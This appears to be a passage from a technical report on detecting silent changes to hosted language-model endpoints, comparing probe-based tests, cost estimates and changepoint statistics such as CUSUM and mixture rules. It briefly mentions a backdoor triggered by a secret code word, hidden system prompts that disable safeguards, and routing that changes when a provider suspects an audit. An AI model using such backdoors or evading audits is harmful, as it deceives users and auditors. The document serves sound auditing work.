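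Gao and colleagues tested the method on five models from the Mistral and Llama families, using 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts. The alterations included watermarking, which biases the choice of words so that software can later recognise the text, and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save money. With ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%.

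Results varied widely around the median. The test had little power to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Many endpoints return only finished text, so an outsider often has to compare characters instead of tokens, which also reduced the test's power. For Llama 3.1 8B, the character version detected 4-bit weights every time, a watermark 32% of the time and 8-bit weights 7% of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate.

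The results on fine-tuning are more encouraging for monitoring with fixed probes. After a model was fine-tuned for one pass on 1,000 examples, the test had more than a 50% chance of detecting the change, even when the training data were computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently affects replies well beyond the subject of the training data, so whoever chooses the probes does not need to predict what the provider will change.

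Gao and colleagues designed the test for occasional audits. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints as different from the published weights. Auditing the most expensive endpoint with Wikipedia prompts cost $0.14. Repeating that audit every hour would cost about $1,200 a year.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system built for continuous use, Stability Monitor. Each round, which they call a fingerprint, takes 800 requests with replies of a few tokens. An embedding model turns every reply into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each prompt, the system computes the energy distance between the old vectors X and the new vectors Y:

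2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

The energy distance is twice the average distance between an old and a new reply, minus the average distances within each group. It is closely related to the MMD and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The system adds up the distances over all prompts, computes a p-value with a permutation test, and combines the p-values from successive rounds into a running measure of evidence. When this measure passes a threshold, the system records a change and adopts the latest fingerprint as its new baseline. The embedding model must itself stay fixed, so a monitor should run its own copy rather than rent one from a provider who might update it.

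In the validation tests, Leshin and colleagues hosted a model themselves, collected hourly fingerprints and then changed something without adjusting the monitor. They replaced a Qwen model with a Llama model, moved from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, switched the serving software from vLLM to Transformers, and reduced the weights of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 16 bits to 8. The system detected each of these changes at the next fingerprint. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests over 18 hours, which is longer than the whole Grok incident of July 2025. Leshin and colleagues report examples of each kind of change, not detection rates over many trials, so the tests give only a rough idea of how reliable the system is.

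Stability Monitor's success with 8-bit weights contrasts with the 7% above, but it used more than three times as many replies and a different model. Leshin and colleagues do not give a price. OpenAI's list prices for GPT-4.1 are $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, a third lower than the prices used in the cost estimates for log-probability tracking. At these list prices, a fingerprint costs about 6 cents if each request takes 20 input tokens and five output tokens, and hourly fingerprints cost about $560 a year.

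### Using a local copy or measuring style

For open-weight models, a monitor can compare the endpoint with a local copy of the model. The rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues sends each of 100 prompts to the endpoint once and to the local copy 100 times. It scores every reply by how unexpected its tokens were. At each position, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' ranks. For each prompt, the monitor then computes the fraction of the 100 local replies that score lower than the endpoint's reply, breaking ties at random.

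If the endpoint serves the same model, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it serves a damaged copy that picks unlikely tokens more often, they bunch towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread. With the fractions sorted as r_(1) ≤ … ≤ r_(n), its statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i)]²

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank-based test with the MMD test, giving each 100 replies from the endpoint. They varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's statistical power over that range, so a test no better than chance would score 0.05, its false-alarm rate. Against hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards, the rank-based test scored 0.86 to 0.90 and MMD 0.75 to 0.82. Against 4-bit weights, the rank-based test scored 0.39 to 0.64 and MMD 0.21 to 0.63. Neither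 test reliably detected 8-bit weights. On Gemma and Mistral models, the rank-based test scored 0.049, no better than chance.

The rank-based test also detected LoRA fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 examples. The learning rate was 10^−4, 100 times that of TinyChange, which supports the suspicion that the benchmark's tiny LoRA updates are harder to detect than commercial ones. A local copy also lets the monitor detect changes made before monitoring began, because it removes the need for a baseline from the endpoint. The test cannot be used on closed models such as GPT or Claude, because the monitor has no local copy of them.

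Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, measured writing style. They asked models for invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and computed features such as length, sentiment, vocabulary and the share of words with more than six letters. They applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to each feature. An alarm from such a test is easy to interpret because it may show directly that replies have become shorter or more cheerful.

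The disadvantage of style tests is that they need a lot of text. Dima and colleagues tested samples of 22,000 texts using perplexity, which measures how well another language model predicts a text. They could not tell when 1% of one model's texts came from its successor, although they could detect a rise from 1% to 5%. One set of 22,000 texts contained 6.2 million tokens, which would cost about $50 at GPT-4.1's list price. Style tests may suit a company that already stores the replies its application receives, but they are far too expensive to run as an hourly probe.

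### Multiple-choice and one-word probes

Language models are poor at choosing at random. A model asked for a number between 1 and 10 may say 7 most of the time, and another model will have a different bias. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use these differences to check relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. Their five prompts, two in Chinese and three in English, each ask for a choice from a short list of items such as letters, numbers or colours. Every audit sends each prompt 50 times (250 requests in total) and compares the answers with a stored baseline of 1,000 answers per prompt from a trusted endpoint.

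The comparison uses Pearson's chi-squared test. Here is an invented example for one prompt:

| Answer | Baseline | New | Expected in new if unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 700 | 25 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 15 | 10.2 |
| Anything else | 100 | 10 | 5.2 |

The expected counts come from pooling both columns. The test squares each difference between an observed and an expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results for the baseline and the new answers. The total here is 9.6, and an unchanged model would produce one at least this large about 0.8% of the time. Malformed answers form their own category, because a model that starts ignoring the format has also changed. The Cauchy combination test merges the five p-values into one.

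Miao and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with one model secretly substituted for the other. For the four claimed models they examined closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over an honest relay and 15 possible substitutes. With only ten answers per prompt, accuracy was 97.8% for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, or roughly $26 to $420 a year if repeated hourly, and each baseline cost between $0.06 and $0.96.

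Most silent updates change a model less than swapping it for another would. At temperature 1, each answer gives little evidence of whether the model has changed. With 250 answers across five prompts, even an ideal test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 90% chance of detecting an update only if the most common answer's share rose from 70% to about 78% on every prompt.

Changes to the settings are a better guide to what a monitor would notice. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but altered its system prompt, temperature or other settings in 26 ways. An alarm in these cases is a mistake when checking a relay's honesty, but a success when looking for silent updates. Sensitivity varied greatly between models. Moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, triggered an alarm in at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt,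 triggered one in at most 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some changes classed as large never triggered an alarm for Claude or DeepSeek. A monitor using these probes should therefore include many more than five, because a change that leaves one favourite the same may still alter another.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used a larger set of 40 questions: ten tasks, such as naming a random city or flipping a coin, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. In a survey of 165 models, the most common answer to a question typically accounted for 71% of replies. Bruckner measured the difference between two sets of answers by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones with no answer in common. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test wrongly rejects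 the right model as often as it wrongly accepts another, was 7.3% with all 40 questions and 10.6% with eight questions and about 120 requests.

At that threshold, a monitor testing every hour with all 40 questions would raise almost two false alarms a day. The real rate could be higher, because Bruckner obtained the two samples from each unchanged model by splitting interleaved replies from the same period. The comparison therefore leaves out any day-to-day drift in serving noise.

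Multiple-choice probes can still work when the provider hides the model's reasoning, because they need only a final answer. This is a practical advantage over border inputs, which need a first token from an endpoint that accepts a temperature near zero. Miao and colleagues switched reasoning off where possible and otherwise chose the lowest setting, allowing up to 1,024 tokens per reply. Bruckner's survey excluded models whose reasoning could not be switched off, so its error rates do not apply to them.

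The table compares the designs. The costs are for a single round and are based on models with different prices, so only large differences in cost are meaningful. The costs for Stability Monitor, the rank-based test and the style features are estimates at OpenAI's list prices for GPT-4.1.

| Design | What it detects | Requests per round | Cost per round | Probes after a change of model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
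| Border inputs | Very small changes to the weights, down to one step of fine-tuning | 15 | $0.00025 | Mostly useless; the monitor must search again |
| Model Equality Testing | Other models, fine-tuning and 4-bit weights; weak on 8-bit weights | 250 | Up to $0.14 | Reusable with a new baseline |
| Stability Monitor | Other models, new serving software and 8-bit weights; slow on a small temperature change | 800 | About $0.06 | Reusable with a new baseline |
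| Rank-based test | Hidden system prompts, fine-tuning and 4-bit weights; weak on 8-bit weights | 100 | About $0.02 for output, plus input and local computing | Reusable if the new weights are public |
| Style features | Changes in length, tone or vocabulary | Thousands | Up to about $50 | Reusable with a new baseline |
| Multiple-choice probes | Other models and many changes of settings, depending on the model | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 | Reusable with a new baseline |
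| One-word probes | Other models, with an error rate of about 11% | 120 | About $0.01 | Reusable with a new baseline |

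## How many probes a real update moves

A monitor records p numbers each round, and an update changes the distribution of some of them. The best way to combine the numbers depends on how many are affected. That count varies with the kind of update. It also depends on what the monitor records, because an update that shifts nearly every token probability may change very few answers.

### Four kinds of sparsity

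Researchers call a change sparse when it touches only a small part of something, but they don't always mean the same part. An update to a hosted model can be sparse in four ways:

- It changes few of the model's weights.
- It shifts few of the probes in the battery, which is the usual meaning in the statistics of detection.
- It alters the frequency of a rare answer to a probe and leaves the common answers almost as frequent as before.
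- It affects few of the requests that users send.

An update can change a single weight and affect every request, yet barely change the first tokens of replies. Suppose a model's output layer adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score, and the provider raises the bias of the token that ends a reply by 1. Wherever the end token had a probability of 50%, it now has 73%, so replies become shorter. At the start of a reply, where the end token might have a probability of 0.1%, it rises to 0.27%, and the log probability of every other token falls by only 0.0017. A monitor that reads first tokens would therefore detect almost no change except in how often this one rare token appears.

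A backdoor can alter nearly all of a model's weights without changing its answers to ordinary probes. For example, an attacker might fine-tune the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret code word.

A routing fault that sends a random 16% of requests to a faulty server can shift every probe without changing any weights. In the earlier "yes" or "no" example, a monitor that records only answers would see an average shift of 0.07 standard deviations. One that records log probabilities would need about six requests on average to get a reply that unmistakably came from the faulty server.

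What the monitor records matters just as much when a rare answer changes. Suppose an answer's share rises from 0.1% to 1% while the most common answer falls from 70% to 69.1%. If the monitor records only whether each reply is the most common answer, the shift is 0.02 standard deviations. If it records the rare answer separately, the shift is 0.28. Training can produce far larger changes of this kind. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compared several fine-tuning methods at the points where they had changed a model's predictions most. One method made tokens with an original probability below 0.1% the most likely token more than ten times as often as the others did.

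### Effective sparsity

Counting the shifted probes can give a misleading picture, because a count treats a tiny shift like a large one. Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, use a measure that takes account of size. Write θ_j for the shift of probe j and ‖θ‖ for the total size of the change. The effective sparsity is the smallest s among 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to p, for which at least s probes satisfy

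|θ_j| ≥ ‖θ‖ / √(s log₂(2p))

With 100 probes, log₂(2p) is 7.64. If a change of total size 1 falls entirely on one probe, the limit for s = 1 is 1/√7.64, or 0.36. Only that probe exceeds the limit, so the effective sparsity is 1.

Now spread the same total size evenly, so that each of the 100 probes shifts by 0.1. For s = 1, 2, 4 and 8, the limit is 0.36, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.13, and no probe reaches it. For s = 16 the limit is 0.09, which all 100 probes exceed, so the effective sparsity is 16. It is smaller than 100 because of the logarithm in the definition. (The paper remarks that effective sparsity equals the number of shifted coordinates when all the shifts are equal, but its formula does not always give that result.)

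| Shifts in a battery of 100 | Total size | Probes shifted | Effective sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of 0.9 and 99 of 0.044 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 61 of 0.128 | 1 | 61 | 8 |
| 100 of 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 16 |

In the second row, every probe moves a little but nearly all the evidence is in one of them, which is a plausible result of an update aimed at one subject. Chen and colleagues place the boundary between sparse and dense changes at an effective sparsity of about √p, which is 10 here. By that approximate standard, even 61 equal shifts count as sparse. Their measure describes shifts in the recorded numbers, so an update's effective sparsity can differ between monitors that record different things.

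### Evidence that weight changes spread widely

The one-letter probe of Chauvin and colleagues provides the strongest evidence that changing a model's weights shifts its token probabilities on most prompts. The letter was unrelated to any of the changes, yet the probe's average area under the ROC curve was 0.915. A variant contributes 0.5 to this average if it leaves the probe's token probabilities unchanged, and 1 if the test separates it perfectly from the original model, so at least 83% of the variants must have shifted those probabilities. If each update had affected only a few prompts, an arbitrary letter would have missed most of the updates.

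Chauvin and colleagues say this breadth arises because fine-tuning and quantisation typically change all of a model's weights. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning in one domain affected replies in others, which matches what Gao, Liang and Guestrin found.

### How many answers flip between versions

Grading the answers as right or wrong gives a different impression. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same questions and a temperature of zero. It counted the questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice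 test of general knowledge and reasoning, and on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH.

| Update | MMLU-Pro answers lost | GSM8K answers lost | MATH answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 277 of 951 (29%) | 85 of 1,047 (8%) | 228 of 1,139 (20%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 234 of 826 (28%) | 132 of 559 (24%) | 248 of 449 (55%) |
| Qwen2 to 2.5 | 274 of 999 (27%) | 45 of 1,075 (4%) | 152 of 2,510 (6%) |
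| Qwen2.5 to 3 | 365 of 1,245 (29%) | 31 of 1,196 (3%) | 180 of 3,437 (5%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 217 of 880 (25%) | 32 of 657 (5%) | 115 of 650 (18%) |

In every case except Mistral on MATH, the new version still got most of the old version's correct answers right. The high rates on MMLU-Pro are probably because many correct answers were partly guesses, which an update can easily change. The models had to answer without working, and the old versions got only 28% to 42% of the 3,000 questions right.

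Overall scores hide much of this movement because gains offset losses. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) writes the change in accuracy, in percentage points, as

Δ = 100 (G − L) / N

where G is the number of answers gained, L the number lost and N the number of questions. Between Llama 3 and 3.1, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only 0.6 points. With L = 277 and N = 3,000, G must be about 259. The grade therefore changed on about 536 questions, or 18% of the test. In a battery of 100 such questions, a monitor that recorded each grade would see about 18 probes change, but one that recorded only the total score would see it fall by less than one point on average. The 18% also leaves out questions on which one wrong answer replaced another. A monitor would notice those too if it recorded the chosen letter instead of the grade.

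These were public releases, and some replaced the model with one of a different size, so many silent updates should flip fewer answers. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) counted answers gained and lost after several kinds of training. Both counts were small when a model that had already learned to follow instructions received a small amount of further training. Such training resembles a routine patch more closely than a change from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 does. Continued training on text from a single field caused moderate losses.

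The affected questions can also differ from one update to the next. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers saved eight snapshots of each model during fine-tuning and found that answers often alternated between right and wrong. On average, models answered up to 25% of the questions in a benchmark correctly at some snapshot but got them wrong at the end. The probes that moved during the last update may therefore not be the ones that move during the next.

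Replies from a hosted model vary by chance, so a flipped answer is not always evidence of an update. Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has really changed. The index divides the change in score on each question by the standard error of the difference, and a ratio beyond 1.96 counts as a reliable change. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 14 of 20 replies before a possible update and 10 of 20 after it. The share has fallen by 0.2 and the standard error from sampling is 0.15, so the ratio is 1.3, which is too small to count as reliable. If 18 of 100 probes exceed 1.96, chance probably accounts for about four of them. The update has then probably moved the other 14, plus any probes whose shifts were too small to register.

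### Why probabilities can move while answers stay the same

An answer at temperature zero depends only on which token has the highest score. The table uses three questions with two possible answers each, and a hypothetical update that lowers the leading answer's score by 0.1 on all three. It compares what three monitors would measure, with shifts given in standard deviations and assuming serving noise of 0.05 in the log probabilities.

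| Lead before the update | Most likely answer | Shift in one answer drawn at temperature 1 | Shift in the runner-up's log probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | Changes | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 1 | Stays the same | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| 5 | Stays the same | 0.01 | 2.0 |

A monitor that records the most likely answer detects a change in one probe out of three, while one that records log probabilities detects a change in most probes. The change in log probabilities is largest where the top answer has the widest lead, provided that the endpoint returns the runner-up's log probability. Answers sampled at temperature 1 also change in most probes, but so slightly that each probe needs hundreds or thousands of replies to reveal it.

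The share of answers that flip depends on how many probes are nearly tied. If the leads on a large battery were spread evenly between 0 and 5, and an update raised half of them by 0.1 and lowered the other half by 0.1, only 1% of the top answers would change. Near-ties seem to be uncommon. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues tried 20,000 short prompts on each of nine models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, or 0.5% to 6%. An unselected battery at temperature zero would therefore consist mostly of probes whose answers a small update cannot change. In a battery made up only of border inputs, the same update is a dense change because nearly all the probes are sensitive to it.

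Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model had been unsure of the lost answers. In the five updates above, a randomly chosen lost answer on MMLU-Pro had lower confidence than a randomly chosen surviving one 74% to 84% of the time, where 50% is chance. This fits the near-tie explanation. The figure was 54% to 68% on GSM8K and 44% to 64% on the programming test HumanEval. A long solution contains many choices, and changing one can spoil the result even if the model was confident on average. Picking probes by the old model's confidence should therefore work better for short answers than for worked solutions.

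Occasionally the text changes but the probabilities stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues saw this on an endpoint run by the provider Chutes, where different tokens appeared with the same probabilities as before. They suspect a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. A monitor that stored only a sorted list of probabilities would have missed this change.

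### Spread within a reply

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured how widely fine-tuning changes a model's token predictions. The main experiments compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for correct answers. At each token in the trained models' solutions to competition mathematics problems, the team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the original and trained models' next-token probabilities differed.

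The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a training method called DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, which constrains the updates more tightly. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, produced much more widespread changes. A provider's choice of training method can therefore affect how many positions an update changes, even when the purpose is the same.

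Log probabilities can shift noticeably even when the divergence is near zero. On the question above with a lead of 5, the update changes the leading answer's probability only from 99.33% to 99.26%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.00001 on a scale that runs to 0.69, yet the runner-up's log probability moves by two standard deviations. In *Sparse but Critical*, the model already gave one token a high probability at most of the low-divergence positions. The result is therefore compatible with the one-letter probe's success, although the study did not compare shifts in log probability with serving noise.

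A few changed tokens can alter a whole reply. When the researchers inserted a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the original model's solutions, they recovered the improvement from training. Inserting the original model's choices into the trained model's solutions removed it. An update that changes few tokens can therefore change many probe replies when a monitor compares complete texts. If each token had an independent 2% chance of changing, a 100-token reply would match the old one only 13% of the time. The models also diverged more, on average, near the start of a reply, which should help monitors that request only a few tokens.

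### Narrow training and edits to single facts

Training meant to change only one behaviour can leave traces elsewhere in a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) concerns traces in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An outsider cannot read activations through an endpoint and has to rely on their effects on the output.

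Knowledge editing is narrower still. It tries to replace a single fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, by altering a small part of the model. Researchers judge an edit partly by its locality, meaning how well it leaves answers to unrelated questions alone. One simple kind of edit adds the product of two vectors, u and v, to a single weight matrix W. If the vector k represents the text at that point in the model, the matrix's output changes from

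W k to W k + u (v · k)

The number v · k measures how far k points in the direction of v. A good edit makes this number large for the subject of the new fact and close to zero for everything else. If it is exactly zero, the edit has no effect on that text at this point in the model. If it is small but not zero, the answer will usually stay the same while the log probabilities shift slightly. An edit can therefore pass a locality test that checks only answers, yet still shift many probes in a monitor that records log probabilities. A LoRA update of rank 8 adds at most eight such products to each matrix it adapts, so how many probes it moves depends on the directions that training selects as well as on the update's size.

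### System prompts, rules and routers

Adding a sentence to the system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but it can shift the reply to any probe, even one on an unrelated subject, because the system prompt is included in every request. Grok's February 2025 instruction about Elon Musk and Donald Trump, for example, was included with every question. Dima and colleagues point out that inserted text could also shift the general mood of a model's replies while each reply looks normal. Such a change would move many probes, each by a small amount.

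How many probes a prompt edit affects seems to depend heavily on the model. Miao and colleagues made changes they classed as large and repeated their five-probe audit 100 times after each. The audits raised an alarm every time for GPT-6 Sol and at least 94% of the time for each change to GLM-5.3. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the large changes were a new persona, a long neutral passage, and instructions to favour the first, last or middle option. Most of these changes triggered an alarm in all 100 audits, but some never did.

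These results do not show how many of the five probes moved, because the audit combines them into one verdict and a single strong shift can trigger an alarm. Sheng and Lu measured flips question by question but left system-prompt changes to future work. With an open-weight model, a monitor's operator can run the battery with and without a given sentence in the system prompt and count the probes that shift. The count may not hold for a closed model, because the four models in the audits differed so much.

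Some rules act only on certain requests. A provider can put software in front of the model that inspects each request and adds an instruction, or sends it to a different model, only when the request meets some condition. Miao and colleagues describe routing of this kind with a formula that, in simpler notation, is

P_served(y | x) = [1 − π(x)] P_old(y | x) + π(x) P_other(y | x)

Here x is the request, y is the reply, and π(x) is the probability that the request goes to the other model. π may depend on the prompt, the customer's service tier, the server load or whether the provider suspects an audit. When π(x) is zero for a probe, the reply's text and log probabilities have exactly the same distribution as before.

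Two routers that divert the same share of requests can affect probe results very differently. If a router diverts one request in 1,000 at random, the average result of every probe moves by a thousandth of the full difference between the models. If it instead diverts every request on one subject, and that subject accounts for one request in 1,000, a battery of 100 prompts drawn at random from user traffic has a 90% chance of containing no affected probe. Any probe on that subject would show the full difference in every round.

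A provider could introduce a restriction like the one in Claude Fable 5, which weakened help with building highly capable AI, by adding a sentence to the system prompt, retraining the model, or using separate software that applies it only to matching requests. The first two methods might also shift the answers to probes about colours or arithmetic. With separate software, those answers would stay exactly the same, and only a probe about building AI could reveal the restriction.

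## Combining the probes so that a change in a few of them shows

An update may shift one probe a lot or every probe a little, and the operator cannot know in advance which to expect. Testing each probe separately misses small shifts that would be obvious together, while averaging all the probes hides a large shift in one of them among the noise from the rest. Statisticians have studied this problem for networks of sensors. The same methods suit a set of prompts because they need only one number per probe per round.

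Before running the detectors, the monitor standardises each probe's number by subtracting its baseline mean and dividing by its baseline standard deviation. The result for probe j in round t, X_t,j, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the change. After the change, its mean is θ_j, the shift of probe j. The theory also assumes the numbers are normally distributed and independent across probes and rounds, which is only roughly true of a real endpoint.

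### The CUSUM for one probe

With standardised numbers, Page's CUSUM for an assumed shift b is

R_t = max(0, R_(t−1) + b(X_t − b/2)), starting from R_0 = 0

The amount added in each round, again the log of a probability ratio, averages −b²/2 before the change and +b²/2 after a shift of exactly b. Here is an invented run with b = 1, in which the mean rises after round 5:

| Round | X_t | Added (X_t − 0.5) | R_t |
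| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The CUSUM was last at zero five rounds ago, which is an estimate of when the change happened. A standard approximation gives a threshold of about 6.7 for an average run length of 5,000 rounds. With that threshold, the mean delay for a shift of 1 is about 14 rounds. To detect shifts in both directions, the monitor runs a second CUSUM with b = −1.

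At the same average run length, a CUSUM takes about 110 rounds to detect a shift of 0.4 with b = 1, but about 63 with b = 0.4. The sizes of the shifts from a real update aren't known in advance, so whoever runs the monitor has to guess b or try several values.

If every θ_j were known, one CUSUM would be enough for the whole battery. It would track the sum of the probes weighted by their shifts, Σ_j θ_j X_t,j / ‖θ‖, which has a standard deviation of 1 and shifts by the total size of the change, ‖θ‖. A change of total size 1 would then take about 14 rounds to detect, whether it fell on one probe or on 2,000. Any delay beyond that comes from not knowing which probes will shift.

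### Adding the CUSUMs or taking the largest

In 2010, Mei proposed running a CUSUM on every probe and raising an alarm when their sum crosses a threshold. Resetting the CUSUMs to zero keeps the unchanged probes from outweighing the changed ones. Suppose 5 probes out of 100 shift by 1 and b = 1. Without resets, the CUSUMs of those 5 probes would rise by a total of 2.5 per round while the other 95 fell by a total of 47.5, so the overall sum would keep falling.

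Even with resets, the unaffected probes add noise. Before a change, the 100 CUSUMs add up to about 53 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (Xie and Siegmund, 2013) reports simulations in which the sum needed a threshold of 88.5 for an average run length of 5,000. If a single probe shifts by 1, its CUSUM has to cover most of the gap of about 35 alone, rising by 0.5 per round, whereas if all 100 shift, each has to rise by only 0.35.

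For a change in a single probe, it is better to look at the largest value. Xie and Siegmund's maximum rule uses the standardised sum of each probe's last g rounds:

U_j(g) = (X_(t−g+1),j + … + X_t,j) / √g

The rule raises an alarm when U_j(g)²/2 crosses a threshold for any probe j and any g up to 200. With 100 probes, the threshold is 12.8, which a probe reaches when U is about 5.1. The rule uses only the probe with the largest value, so it gains little when many probes shift together.

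### Giving weight only to probes that look shifted

Xie and Siegmund's mixture statistic is a compromise between the sum and the maximum. It assumes that a fraction f of the probes shifts, and calculates

max over g of Σ_j ln(1 − f + f exp(U_j(g)²/2))

where negative values of U count as zero. (To detect falls as well as rises, the monitor repeats the calculation with the signs reversed.) When U is small, the 1 − f dominates and the probe contributes almost nothing. When U is large, the probe contributes about U²/2 + ln f, nearly its full evidence.

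Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, replaced the contribution of each probe with

ln[1 + f(λ exp(U²/4) − 1)], where λ = 2(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.83

The 4 comes from working out how many high values are too many to be chance. Among p unaffected probes, roughly p·exp(−u²/2) exceed a level u by chance. That count fluctuates by about its square root, so the smallest noticeable excess, as a fraction of all the probes, is about exp(−u²/4)/√p. Chan's score gives the most weight to values that would be surprising on this scale.

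The table shows how far one probe moves each statistic towards its alarm threshold, for 100 probes, f = 0.1 and an average run length of 5,000:

| U for the probe | Plain sum of U²/2 | Xie and Siegmund | Chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 23% | 52% | 89% |

A value of 5 is very strong evidence from one probe, but it takes the plain sum less than a quarter of the way to an alarm.

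Xie and Siegmund simulated delays for a battery of 100 in which each affected probe shifts by 1, and Chan added results for the new score. Both used f = 0.1 for their own statistics and an average run length of about 5,000:

| Rule | 1 probe shifts | 3 shift | 5 shift | 10 shift | 30 shift | All 100 shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 25.5 | 18.1 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
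| Mei's sum | 53.2 | 23.0 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Xie and Siegmund | 31.6 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Chan | 26.8 | 13.4 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The maximum and the sum take equally long to detect a change when 5 probes shift. Chan's score takes about as long as the maximum when a single probe shifts and is faster than the other rules in every other case. The sum gets slower as the number of probes grows. With 10,000 streams, of which one shifts, the sum took 247 rounds, against 33 for the maximum and 38 for Chan's score.

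Mei's sum does not assume that all the probes change in the same round, which could be an advantage if a provider updated its servers one after another and sent different prompts to different servers. In Chan's simulations with staggered shifts of 1, however, the sum was slower, taking 11.9 rounds compared with 10.4 for Chan's score with f = 0.3.

The monitor also has to choose f. Xie and Siegmund found that the exact value mattered little, and that setting it too high did less harm than setting it too low. They also ran two versions side by side, with f = 0.02 and f = 0.33, on 400 streams. When one stream shifted by 1.5, the pair took 17.8 rounds to detect it, against 23.3 for a single version with f = 0.1. When 40% of the streams shifted by 0.2, the pair took 12.3 rounds and the single version took 14.4.

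### Why a fixed window misses small changes

In these simulations, both mixture rules looked back at most 200 rounds. Xie and Siegmund point out that this window sets a minimum size of change that the rule can detect efficiently. The delay is approximately 2 × threshold / ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the total size of the change, as long as the delay is well below the length of the window. With a threshold of 19.5, the formula gives a delay of 200 rounds when the total size is 0.44.

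Below that size, waiting longer does not help. Once 200 rounds have passed since the change, the window contains only new data, and the statistic stops growing. If one probe shifts by 0.25, its U over 200 rounds averages 3.5, short of the 5.1 that the maximum rule requires, so an alarm depends on a chance fluctuation. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, Xie and Siegmund's rule took about 3,600 rounds to detect a change of total size 0.25 spread over 100 probes, not much less than the 5,000 rounds between false alarms.

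A longer window fixes this but takes more memory and computing time. Chan's theory uses window lengths that grow geometrically beyond a certain point, so a few of them cover a long history. The simulations did not include that version.

### ocd: a grid of assumed shifts

Chen, Wang and Samworth designed their method, ocd (for "online changepoint detection"), to work with a fixed amount of memory and no window. It uses the time since each CUSUM was last zero to decide how far to look back in the other probes. Each round has four steps:

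1. The monitor sets β, the smallest total size worth detecting, once at the start. This gives a grid of assumed shifts, b = ±β/√(2^ℓ log₂(2p)) for ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With 100 probes and β = 1, the grid has eight sizes in each direction, from 0.36 down to 0.03.
2. It updates a CUSUM for every probe and every assumed shift, 1,600 in all. The largest of them is the diagonal statistic.
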